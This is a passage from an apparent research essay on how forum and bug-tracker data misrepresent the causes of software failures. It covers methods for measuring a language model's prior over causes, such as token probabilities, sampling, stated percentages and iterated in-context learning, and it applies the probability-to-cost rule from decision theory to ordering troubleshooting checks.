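Figures from a real service suggest that code changes fix few failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft. Code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. If both figures refer to the same incidents, engineers ended at least 65% of the incidents caused by code bugs without changing any code. A benchmark that included only failures fixed by code changes would miss more than 90% of all the incidents.

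Engineers on call have tight deadlines, so they prefer quick measures such as a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version. A rollback counts as a generic fix because it can work whatever is wrong with the new version. The engineers may well have corrected the code later, but the 7.6% figure covers only what they did to end the incident.

A fair comparison between forums and Defects4J would have to exclude every failure in the forum sample that people fixed without changing code. It could then show whether forums over-represent some kinds of code repair, but it would include no generic fixes.

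### Records closer to natural frequencies

Automatic logs have an advantage over forums and bug trackers because they record failures whether or not anyone reports them. *Programmers' Build Errors* (Seo, Sadowski and colleagues, 2014) analysed 26.6 million builds that thousands of developers at Google produced in nine months. A sample that large can capture the trivial failures that people fix in a minute and never mention.

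Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected 6,854,271 builds from 3,799 open-source Java projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Compiler Errors in Continuous Integration*. In continuous integration, developers merge their changes frequently, and a server builds and tests the project each time. Of the builds collected, 1,487,925 had broken. Compiler errors, which occur when the compiler can't translate the source code, broke 171,043 of these, or 11%.

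Zhang and colleagues cite two other studies. Compiler errors caused 9% of broken builds in a study of 349 open-source projects and 26% in a study of industrial builds. The industrial study included only 69 failures, so the true share there could be from about 17% to 38%, but even the low end is above 11%.

The share of broken builds caused by compiler errors also varies widely between projects. Of the 3,008 projects with at least 20 broken builds, 603 had none caused by compiler errors, while 101 had at least half caused by them. Someone diagnosing a failure in one project would do better to use that project's history than the average.

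Some of the 603 projects had no compiler errors because most of their builds broke before reaching the compiler. Their developers had configured the server incorrectly and then ignored the failures. One configuration fault could produce hundreds of broken builds but would appear on a forum once, if at all. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to count failed builds or distinct faults, and use the same rule for the forum.

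Build servers are also unusually clean, like Huang and Wang's virtual machines. Each build starts by copying the project into a virtual environment, so stale files would be rare in these logs even if they were common elsewhere.

Bug reports cover a wider range of failures. After discarding to-do lists and suggestions for improvement, Catolino and colleagues had 1,139 reports from 119 projects. Faults in the program's logic accounted for 41.3%, problems with the graphical interface for 17% and configuration for 16%. Test code made up 7%, performance 4%, databases 3%, and network, security and permission problems around 4% each. The distributions were similar in all three families of projects, which is some evidence that they would hold elsewhere.

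These categories don't match the four causes in the example well. "Configuration" includes both wrong file paths and external libraries that need updating, so it combines parts of B and D. "Graphical interface" describes where a fault appears more than what caused it. No category covers damaged local files, and people who reported such a problem would probably have learned that it was not a bug in the project.

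Outage reports from cloud companies point to configuration more strongly. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) sorts outages from a year of Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reports into seven classes of cause. Configuration errors were the most common cause overall, and by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions. The causes of single-region outages were more evenly mixed, and overload and failing machines were also prominent.

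However, 122 of the outages, or 45.69%, had no reported cause. If configuration errors caused half of the outages with a known cause, their share of all outages could be anything from 27% to 73%, depending on what caused the rest. Talluri and colleagues left Amazon's cloud out of this analysis because Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. They also warn that human and economic incentives affect what operators report, so the missing causes are unlikely to be a random selection.

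Reports collected from users show how different a failure can look from outside. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, had a major outage on July 13, 2020. The company noticed it at 4:06 UTC and found the cause at 5:53. At first nobody reported it to an outage-tracking site, because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Complaints increased as Europeans started work, when the company was already repairing the fault. If the fault had occurred a few hours later, it would presumably have led to many more complaints, and perhaps to many more forum threads.

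Across the 12 services in the user data, the most common complaint was "Mobile app not working". Talluri and colleagues could not tell whether the fault was in the app or in the cloud service behind it. Clearing the app's cache might help with a fault in the app, but usually not with one in the cloud service.

### Stack Overflow and GitHub

Two studies have compared the mix of faults on Stack Overflow with the mix on GitHub, for programs that use five deep-learning libraries, including Keras and TensorFlow. Both concluded that the two sites were largely alike. If that is right, it is evidence against the suspicion that forums distort the picture of why software fails.

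The earlier study, *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), identified 415 bugs in Stack Overflow posts and 555 in GitHub commits. (A commit is a recorded set of changes to a project's files. A different Islam led the study of package managers.) The posts had to contain code and have a score above 5, and the best accepted answer had to correct the way the program used the library. The commits were a random 100 per library from those with "fix" in the title.

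These rules exclude most generic fixes from both the Stack Overflow and GitHub samples. A post whose accepted answer was "reinstall TensorFlow" would not count, and a reinstallation leaves no commit on GitHub. Agreement between the two sites could therefore show, at most, that Stack Overflow is a fair sample of faults in code.

Much of the same team followed up with *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (Islam, Pan and colleagues, 2020). They found usable fixes for 320 of the Stack Overflow bugs and 347 of the GitHub bugs, and sorted the fixes into 15 patterns. They compared the two distributions with a t-test, which gave a p-value of 0.83, and concluded that the distributions were similar.

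A t-test is the wrong tool for this because it checks whether two groups of numbers have different averages, relative to the scatter inside each group. The shares of 15 patterns always add up to 100%, so their average is always 6.67%, however they are distributed. In the app example, the forum shares and the reference shares both average 25%. A t-test on them would give a p-value of 1, which would look like the strongest possible agreement even though the distance between them is 0.30.

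The reported p-value is 0.83, not 1, so the test must have used something other than two complete sets of shares. Islam and colleagues do not say what. Using the raw counts gives a similar p-value of about 0.80, but that test would compare averages of 21.3 and 23.1 fixes per pattern, which differ only because one sample has 320 fixes and the other 347.

The published percentages for each library make it possible to recover the counts and compare the sites properly. These are the five most common patterns:

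| Fix | Stack Overflow | GitHub | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the shape of the input data | 18.8% | 7.5% | +1.32 |
| Correct the connections in the network | 17.8% | 14.1% | +0.34 |
| Change the type of the input data | 13.8% | 13.0% | +0.08 |
| Correct the size of the network's layers | 9.7% | 15.6% | −0.68 |
| Adapt the code to a new library version | 6.6% | 17.6% | −1.42 |

Over all 15 patterns, the total variation distance is 0.22. Chance alone would produce about 0.10 with samples of this size. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts pattern by pattern, gives a p-value far below 0.001. This p-value is somewhat too low because fixes in the same commit are not independent, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

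Combining the libraries also hides part of the difference between GitHub and Stack Overflow, because opposite differences partly cancel out. The distance between the two sites is 0.35 for Keras and 0.49 for TensorFlow. For instance, corrections to layer size are much more common on GitHub for Keras (26.3% against 7.0%) but much more common on Stack Overflow for TensorFlow (13.6% against 3.3%).

The 2019 study used t-tests differently, with one for each type of bug and each root cause. Every test compared five percentages from Stack Overflow with five from GitHub, one per library. This avoids the problem of equal averages, but five numbers on each side are very few. Changes in a library's interface show how much the tests could miss:

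| Share of bugs due to interface changes | Caffe | Keras | TensorFlow | Theano | Torch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| GitHub | 0% | 51% | 58% | 0% | 2% |

The average is 5.6% on Stack Overflow and 22.2% on GitHub. The GitHub figures vary so much between libraries that the p-value is still 0.25, and Islam and colleagues classed the cause as having a similar pattern on both sites. A high p-value means the test didn't detect a difference, but that doesn't show there is none, especially with so little data.

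Library misuse, where programmers call a function without fully understanding its requirements, was more common on Stack Overflow for every library. It caused between 7% and 15% of the bugs there and between 0% and 4% of the GitHub bugs (p = 0.0003). This fits Huang and Wang's suggestion that outsiders ask most of the questions about building a project. People who misunderstand a library are likely to ask for help, and project maintainers are more likely to know it well.

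Another reason Stack Overflow has few questions about version problems may be that one answered question is enough for everyone who searches for the same error message. When an update breaks thousands of programs in the same way, each project still needs its own repair. If so, forums would tend to under-represent the faults that affect the most people. Counting views might correct for this better than counting threads, although view counts have problems too.

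GitHub is also a biased reference. Developers may label some repairs with a word other than "fix", and sampling 100 commits per library gives a little-used library as much weight as a popular one. The number of bugs per commit also varied, so 348 of the 555 GitHub bugs came from Keras. The distances measure disagreement between two imperfect records, and either could be closer to the truth.

Stack Overflow fixes also vary in quality. Islam and colleagues checked the replies to 100 randomly chosen fixes in the 2020 study and found that 29 of the fixes had introduced a new bug. Nine of the 320 fixes on Stack Overflow only added code to monitor the training process, which helps locate a fault but doesn't repair it.

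### A matched pair

A better comparison would use the same tool, symptom, years and labels on both sides. Maven and Gradle builds are the best candidate. Lou and colleagues have already labelled 465 build failures from Stack Overflow, though the comparison would have to leave out those that involve a third tool, Ant. Zhang and colleagues have the complete logs of nearly 1.5 million broken builds. The periods overlap well, since the forum threads date from 2008 to 2019 and Zhang and colleagues selected their projects in 2018.

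A common set of labels is missing. Researchers could draw a random sample of broken builds, find the next build of the same project that passed, and see what changed in between. Two coders would then apply Lou and colleagues' categories to the changes, preferably without knowing the forum results. Consecutive failed builds with the same cause would count as one fault.

Researchers could also use the logs to count failures that went away without the developers repairing anything, which forums rarely record. The server in Zhang and colleagues' study can run builds on a schedule, whether or not anyone has changed the code. If a scheduled build fails and the next one passes with the same code, the fault was either transient or somewhere outside the project, such as a brief outage at an online package store. The share of such cases would be a direct estimate of how often simply trying again works,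 with no need to guess the cause from the fix.

Stale files on developers' own machines and failures of ordinary people's phones and laptops would still be missing. A diary study could help with both. Researchers would ask a random sample of people to record every failure for a few months, including those that went away after a restart. They would also need to examine some of the devices before anyone restarted them or cleared any data, because a successful fix often destroys the evidence of what was wrong.

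## Measuring a model's prior over causes

A language model has no stored table of causes and their probabilities, so researchers have to infer these probabilities from its answers. The four main ways to do this can give very different results for the same model.

| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of each listed cause as the next token | The model's weights, or a service that returns token probabilities |
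| Repeated samples | Asks for the cause many times and counts the first diagnoses | Any chatbot |
| Stated percentages | Asks for a percentage for each listed cause | Any chatbot |
| Iterated in-context learning | Uses each answer to generate the evidence in the next question | Any chatbot, and a program that generates the evidence |

### Token probabilities

The researcher describes the symptom, lists the causes as A, B, C and D, and asks the model for a single letter. Before producing the letter, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The researcher divides the probability of each of the four letters by their total.

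Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all valid answers among the top five tokens and sets aside any result where the sum is below 90%. The same rule would suit a list of causes. If the four letters total only 60%, dividing by that total turns a probability of 30% into 50% and hides that the model might well have answered something else.

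A model may also favour whichever cause comes first, or the letter A. With four causes, the researcher can ask four times and start the list at a different cause each time, so that every cause appears once in every position. Averaging the results cancels much of the preference. (Content-free calibration, which estimates the preference from a question with a blank symptom, is another remedy.)

Measuring the probability of a cause's name instead of its letter avoids this problem but splits the probability among synonyms. Suppose a model gives 20% to "corrupted cache", 15% to "stale cache", 10% to "bad temporary files" and 25% to "wrong configuration". Configuration looks like the most likely cause, although the three names for cache trouble total 45%. Long names are also at a disadvantage, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

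Token probabilities can also be too extreme. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier evidence that they are usually concentrated on far fewer answers than human opinions are. If a model reasons before it answers, it will often have settled on a cause before it writes the answer letter, in which case the letter's probability is a poor measure of the model's prior.

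### The first diagnosis in repeated samples

Here the researcher asks "What is the most likely cause?" without giving a list, starts a new chat each time, and codes the first cause in each answer. The coders can group different words for the same cause. The sample-size formula for forum threads also works better here because a new chat contains no earlier replies to copy.

The count depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. If a model's probabilities for one-token answers matched the forum shares in the invented example, A would make up 50% of answers at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.2.

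Even at a temperature of 1, the counts may not match the prior, because the question is about the most likely cause. A model that gives A a probability of 50% could correctly answer A every time. Repeated sampling can also be impractical in a large study. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, judged it infeasible for their work on choices such as which of 300 airports a traveller would fly to, and asked models to state the whole distribution instead.

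### Stated percentages

The researcher can also ask the model to give each cause a percentage, with an "other" category and a total of 100. It's best to ask about all the causes in one question. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) put related forecasting questions to three models. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, their probabilities broke basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one scenario.

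Models tend to state round figures. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models usually state their confidence in an answer as a multiple of 5 between 80% and 100%. Rounding matters most for rare causes. Rounding 2% up to 5% adds 1.32 to the log ratio, as much as the forum's entire overstatement of damaged cached files in the example.

On some tasks, stated distributions are more accurate than sampled ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two on nine tasks about how groups of people behave, and most general-purpose models did better when they stated the distribution. Centaur-70B, a model built to predict human behaviour, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated the distribution.

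However, accuracy is the wrong reason to choose a method here. A model might state accurate percentages because its training data covered the causes of crashes, and still name a damaged cache first whenever a user describes a crash. A researcher who chose stated percentages because they are closer to the truth would then miss the skew they are looking for.

### Iterated in-context learning

Psychologists use iterated learning to estimate people's priors without asking for percentages. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it to language models. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked what age he would live to. If the answer was 80, a program picked a random age between 1 and 80 and put it in the next question. After enough rounds, the answers should no longer depend on the starting age.

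In troubleshooting, the model would name a cause and the program would draw evidence that such a cause might produce. Take the invented log line, which appears in 60% of failures due to C (a defect in the new code) and 20% of the others. Suppose that the model's prior equals the forum shares, and that it names each cause as often as its posterior probability requires. A chain that starts at C runs like this:

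1. The program includes the log line in the question with a probability of 0.6.
2. The model names a cause. It names C 25% of the time if the line is there and 5.3% of the time if it isn't.
3. The overall chance that it names C is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5.3% = 17.1%.
4. The program draws new evidence for whichever cause the model named, and the cycle repeats.

Across many such chains, the share at C falls from 100% to 17.1%, then 10.6%, then 10.0%, which is the model's prior for C. The share at A rises from 0% to 46.1%, then 49.7%, then 50.0%.

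The shares settle at the prior because another round leaves those proportions unchanged. If the causes occur in their prior proportions, drawing evidence for each produces pairs of cause and evidence in the proportions P(cause) × P(evidence | cause). Among pairs with the same evidence, the causes therefore follow the posterior distribution. The model replaces each cause with a new draw from that posterior, so the mix of causes stays the same. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

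The argument holds only if the model samples its answers from its posterior and uses the same prior in every round. The program's likelihoods must also match the model's. In the example, a small mismatch has little effect. If the model assigns the line a likelihood of 0.9 under C while the program uses 0.6, the chains settle at 8.9% for C instead of 10%. For real failures, though, someone would have to find out how often each cause produces each kind of evidence.

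#### The causal strength experiment

Zhu and Griffiths first tried the method on causal strength. GPT-4 received counts for two groups of 16 DNA fragments, one with exposure to a protein and one without, showing how many fragments in each group had an active gene. It then estimated w₀, the chance that background causes activate the gene, and w₁, the chance that the protein activates a gene that is otherwise off. The program combined the two estimates:

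P(active with protein) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, for example, the gene is active in 79% of the exposed fragments. The program drew new counts from these probabilities for the next question.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1, with 25 chains from each of four starting points. The answers settled by round 7, or by round 8 in a version where the protein switches genes off. The resulting priors resembled those from experiments with people, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human data existed only as published plots.

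The researchers also tested whether the priors could predict new judgments by GPT-4. In the first version of the experiment, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, with a typical error of 0.19. A uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.85 and an error of 0.21. In the second version, the recovered prior had the higher correlation (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26). These small differences are only modest evidence that the chains found something GPT-4 uses. The experiment also measured assumptions about how strongly a cause acts, whereas a prior over faults is about how often each fault occurs.

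#### When a chain finds a false prior

In another of their tasks, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program used that prediction to draw the next ten flips, and the process repeated. Most chains of predictions ended near 0% or 100% heads. Taken literally, this means GPT-4's prior was that any given coin nearly always lands on the same side.

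Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation: a model may just repeat the proportion it sees. After seven heads in ten flips, such a model predicts 70% heads. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might include five heads or eight, and the count keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The chance of ending at 10 equals the starting proportion, so 30% of chains that start from three heads end with all heads, whereas a true prior would not depend on the starting point.

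They test this by starting chains from different values. On coins, GPT-4o mini's chains ended in different places depending on where they started, much as the explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start. On life expectancy, all six models they tried did too.

A model can pass this test and still give a misleading estimate of its prior. GPT-4o's coin chains always ended near 100% heads, which Cui and Yu attribute to the model never predicting zero heads. In the troubleshooting example, a model that always named the most probable cause would answer A with or without the log line, so every chain would end at A and a prior of 50% would look like 100%. Repeating one question many times with the same evidence is a useful check. If the answers hardly vary, the chain is probably not sampling from a posterior.

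Evidence is mixed on whether models update as the method assumes. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that they broadly do, and that most deviations came from poor priors. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that when a model answered the same question repeatedly with its own answers in view, its probabilities drifted at first, so each round of a chain should probably have its own chat.

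### Whether the probabilities fit together

If a model has a prior in any useful sense, its probability for a cause before seeing evidence should equal the average of its probabilities after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Under the forum prior, the log line appears 24% of the time, and the probability of A is 41.7% when it appears and 52.6% when it doesn't. The weighted average, 0.24 × 41.7% + 0.76 × 52.6%, is 50%, the prior for A. A researcher can ask a model for all four numbers and check whether they are consistent.

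Yamin, Tang and colleagues ran this check on medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). The language models' mismatches were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for priors, likelihoods and posteriors separately. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The median prior that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude. They then told the models that one of the two had performed surgery and asked for a new probability, the posterior. For the likelihoods, the models estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji ran 420 sessions with each model at a temperature of 1.

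In at least 99% of sessions, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Under Bayes' rule, the person who operated must then be the doctor, whatever the prior. The reported posteriors were close to 100%, but evidence this decisive is a poor test of whether a model uses its prior. A troubleshooting study should choose evidence that every candidate cause could produce.

The order of the questions also mattered. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it estimated the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last. The effect of order was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. Asking about likelihoods can change the posterior, so it is better to measure each quantity in a separate chat.

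*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to test whether models update as Bayes' rule requires. One test measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised the probability of Jane Austen relative to Shakespeare as a favourite author. The models were pretrained only, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but on average all of them updated less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. If that also held for diagnosis, a bad prior would take more evidence to correct than Bayes' rule implies. However, errors in measuring the likelihoods would also make the updates look too small.

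Sometimes new evidence makes a model's probabilities worse. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) showed seven models part of a patient's record and then the rest, and each time asked for a one-letter answer on whether the patient had diabetes. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability predicted the diagnosis less well after the full record than after the partial one.

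Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and gave newer models a prior and all the likelihoods. The models' updates were badly wrong without reasoning but almost exact with it, and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning identified proteins as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule. Current models can therefore do the calculation when they are given a prior. But a user with a crashing app describes only a symptom, so the model has to use its own prior over causes.

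A skewed prior might also matter less than it seems. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They found that updates that broke Bayes' rule often led to better results than exact calculation from the models' own probabilities, and concluded that those probabilities describe the world incorrectly. A model could therefore state a bad prior over causes and still diagnose well without reasoning from it.

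### Whether stated beliefs match decisions

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They used four medical tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children) and four model settings (GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout). Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The model stated the probability that the patient had the condition in one chat, and in a separate chat it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

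If a model's stated probability includes everything the model uses about the patient's condition, someone who knows that probability should not be able to predict the condition better by also knowing the model's choice. Knowing the choice did improve predictions in all 16 combinations of task and model setting, so the choices contained information that the stated probabilities left out.

The omission was small for most of the models. Adding the choice reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but by 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

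As the stated probability rises, the choices should also shift steadily towards diagnosing the condition. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with a weaker version of this pattern, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it. Pal and colleagues had less encouraging results with bets on future events, where no model bet in line with its own probabilities more than 79% of the time.

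These tasks are from medicine and forecasting, so they are only analogous to troubleshooting, but the first test would transfer easily. If a model's first suggested action helps predict the true cause even when we already know its stated percentages, those percentages leave out information the model uses.

### A protocol for failures

A study of one symptom could proceed as follows:

1. **Match the categories.** Use the same causes as the reference shares, with an "other" category.
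2. **Separate cause from action.** Ask "What is the cause?" and "What should I do first?" in different chats. Only the answers about the cause give model shares, because a cheap check may deserve to come first even when its cause is unlikely.
3. **Add evidence second.** Give the symptom alone, then start a new chat and give the symptom with a log line or similar evidence. The change shows whether the evidence overcomes any skew.
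4. **Vary the wording.** Write at least 20 versions of the question, some like forum posts and some like bug reports, and rotate any list of causes.
5. **Repeat each version.** Use the default temperature, and run models with and without reasoning if both are available.
6. **Compare methods.** Collect both first diagnoses and stated percentages, and add token probabilities where the service provides them. Report the results separately.

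The prior needs to be measured separately for each model, because Huang and colleagues found that outputs differed more between Llama models of different sizes than between prompts given to any one model.

The intervals should reflect the variation between wordings. Suppose a model answers each of 20 wordings 80 times, and damaged cached files have an average share of 50%. Treating all 1,600 answers as independent gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. If the share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is about 7 points. A reference share of 20%, estimated from a sample of 100 failures, has a margin of about 8 points. The skew is the difference between the two shares, 30 points, with a combined margin of 10 or 11 points.

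## Telling a wrong belief from a sensible order of checks

A chatbot that tells people to clear the cache first may still correctly judge that damaged cached files are a fairly unlikely cause. Clearing a cache takes a couple of minutes, and it can make sense to try a quick check first even if it usually fails. A test for skewed assumptions therefore has to separate what a model assumes about causes from the time and effort needed to check them.

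### Probability divided by cost

A simple rule from decision theory finds the best order of checks by dividing the probability of each cause by the time or money needed to check for it, then ranking the results from highest to lowest. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) derives the rule for two components and applies a more elaborate version to printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. The idea goes back to the 1950s.

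The rule assumes that there is exactly one fault, and that the effort a check takes doesn't depend on earlier checks. It also assumes that each check always fixes the cause it targets and has no effect on the others, and that the only new information after a check is whether the failure has gone away.

These are the four causes from the invented example, with invented costs in minutes:

| Cause | Reference share (p) | Cost of the check | Probability per minute |
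|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged cached files | 20% | 2 | 10% |
| B: wrong configuration | 30% | 10 | 3% |
| C: defect in the new code | 25% | 60 | 0.42% |
| D: incompatible dependency | 25% | 15 | 1.67% |

The best order is A, B, D, C. The first check always takes place, and each later one takes place only if all the earlier ones failed, so the average time is

2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.25 × 60 = 32.5 minutes

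Someone who went by probability alone would check B first and A last. C and D are equally likely, so if the quicker of those two checks goes first, the order is B, D, C, A, which takes 47.9 minutes on average. The faster order starts with the cache (A), even though it is the least likely cause.

If repairing the damaged files required a 30-minute reinstall, A would have only 0.67% per minute and would fall to third, between D and C. The average in that order would be 49 minutes, compared with 60.5 for someone who still started with A.

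To prove the rule, take any order and consider two neighbouring checks, j and k. Let R be the probability that every earlier check has failed. The pair adds this much to the average cost:

- with j first: R × cⱼ + (R − pⱼ) × cₖ
- with k first: R × cₖ + (R − pₖ) × cⱼ

The first amount minus the second is pₖ × cⱼ − pⱼ × cₖ, so putting j first takes less time exactly when pⱼ ÷ cⱼ is greater than pₖ ÷ cₖ. The swap doesn't affect the other checks, because the earlier ones are already done and the later ones happen only if both j and k fail, which is equally likely in either order. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair saves time. Repeating such swaps produces the rule's order, so no other order can be faster. For example, changing B, A, D, C to A, B, D, C saves 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 minutes.

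Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment*, account separately for inspecting a part and repairing it. The repair takes the same time whenever the fault turns up, so only the inspection time affects the order of checks. If C's 60 minutes consisted of 5 minutes of inspection and 55 of repair, C would move up to second place. But some parts are nearly impossible to inspect. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a printer's driver file, which is easy to reinstall from disk but very hard to check for damage. Reinstalling it is both the check and the fix, as with most generic fixes, so all the time it takes counts.

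### The same advice from different beliefs

Someone who took the forum shares as probabilities, with A at 50%, would also get the order A, B, D, C. If the other three causes keep their relative proportions, clearing the cache should come first whenever A's probability is above about 7%. The advice to start with the cache is therefore compatible with almost any belief about how likely A is.

Even strong evidence may not change the first step. When the prior is accurate, the log line in the earlier example raises the probability of C to 50% and lowers that of A to 13.3%, but the best order of checks is still A, B, D, C, so a researcher who marked "clear the cache" as a wrong diagnosis would be penalising the best advice.

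The order in which people check for faults can also conflict with their own beliefs about which faults are likely. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988) asked motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check for faults, how likely each fault was and how long each check took. For an engine that idled poorly, one mechanic gave an air leak a probability of 53% and a wrong idle speed 26%. Each check took 15 minutes, but the mechanic's routine was to check the idle speed first and the air leak third. Following the rule would have cut the average time from 50 minutes to 32. Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the average saving was 14%.

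The mechanic with the 50-minute routine accepted the new order once Kalagnanam and Henrion explained it. The other rejected the rule, preferring to follow the causal path through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion suspect the routines might have evolved to make money by taking as long as customers would tolerate. Inferring beliefs from actions requires knowing what the actions are for, which is no clearer for a chatbot than it was for the mechanics.

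The mechanics also disagreed about which faults were most common. Kalagnanam and Henrion think this was partly because dealerships service newer motorcycles than independent garages do. Both mechanics could have been right about the machines they saw. Likewise, a model's shares may differ from the reference shares because the two describe different sets of failures.

### Where the rule fails

A restart can erase evidence, which breaks the assumption that the time each check takes doesn't depend on earlier steps. Suppose clearing the cache also deletes the log, and without the log the check for C takes 120 minutes instead of 60. The order A, B, D, C then takes 47.5 minutes on average, hardly better than the 47.9 minutes for leaving the cache until last. Copying the log first, which takes one minute, brings the average back down to 33.5 minutes. A repair can also make earlier observations out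 of date, so Heckerman and colleagues discard any observation that the repair could have changed.

Reinstalling takes time and can also lose data, as in the Google Authenticator case. If the 30-minute reinstall also had a 5% chance of destroying ten hours of work, the expected loss would add another 30 minutes, and A would fall to last place. It makes little sense to convert the loss of something irreplaceable, such as family photographs, into minutes, and a backup should come first whatever the probabilities are.

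The rule ignores the harm that delay can cause. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort who has a 52% chance of gastroesophageal disease and a 4% chance of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. With the paper's illustrative risks, the dissection accounts for over a third of the patient's chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. A failing disk is a similar case in troubleshooting, because the user could lose more files with every hour spent on easy checks.

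The rule also ends the search once the symptom disappears. When the fault comes back, as the memory leaks did in Candea and colleagues' experiment, someone has to repeat the quick fix. A two-minute restart every day takes an hour over a month, which is the time needed to find the defect in the new code.

If an app has two faults, repairing one leaves it broken, and the user may conclude that the repair was useless and undo it. Lín (2013) notes in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* that the best order of checks is still easy to compute if the faults occur independently, but not if one makes another more likely.

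The best order is also hard to compute when one fix can address several causes, as generic fixes often do. If clearing the cache also cured 30% of the dependency faults, its chance of success would rise from 20% to 27.5% without any change in beliefs about the causes. The natural method is to recalculate the ratios after each failed fix. According to Lín, this method never takes more than four times the minimum effort on average, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A model may therefore suggest a restart first because it addresses many causes, although none of them is especially likely.

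### Asking for the cause alone

The simplest test is to ask for the cause and the first step in separate chats, which is already part of the protocol for failures. Yamin and colleagues give a medical example of why the difference matters. A chatbot that fails to ask follow-up questions might be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it might treat questions as a burden on the user, and the two problems need different remedies.

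Asking a model what caused a failure is only useful if its answer is related to its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They asked models for 16 outputs on each of 500 cases per domain, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They checked whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict all the outputs. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. One stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance in the best models, but considerably less in weak ones.

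However, a model's belief can change while it reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in the reasoning typically explained about half the variation in the models' stated probabilities. Answers about the cause and the first step, if they come from separate chats, may therefore disagree by chance, which is another reason to repeat each question.

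### Varying the cost of the fix

A second test keeps the symptom fixed and changes the stated cost of clearing the cache. Clearing it should drop behind the configuration check when its cost passes

10 minutes × (probability of A ÷ probability of B)

This switch point is 6.7 minutes for a model with the reference shares and 25 minutes for one with the forum shares. At a stated time of 15 minutes, the two models would give different advice.

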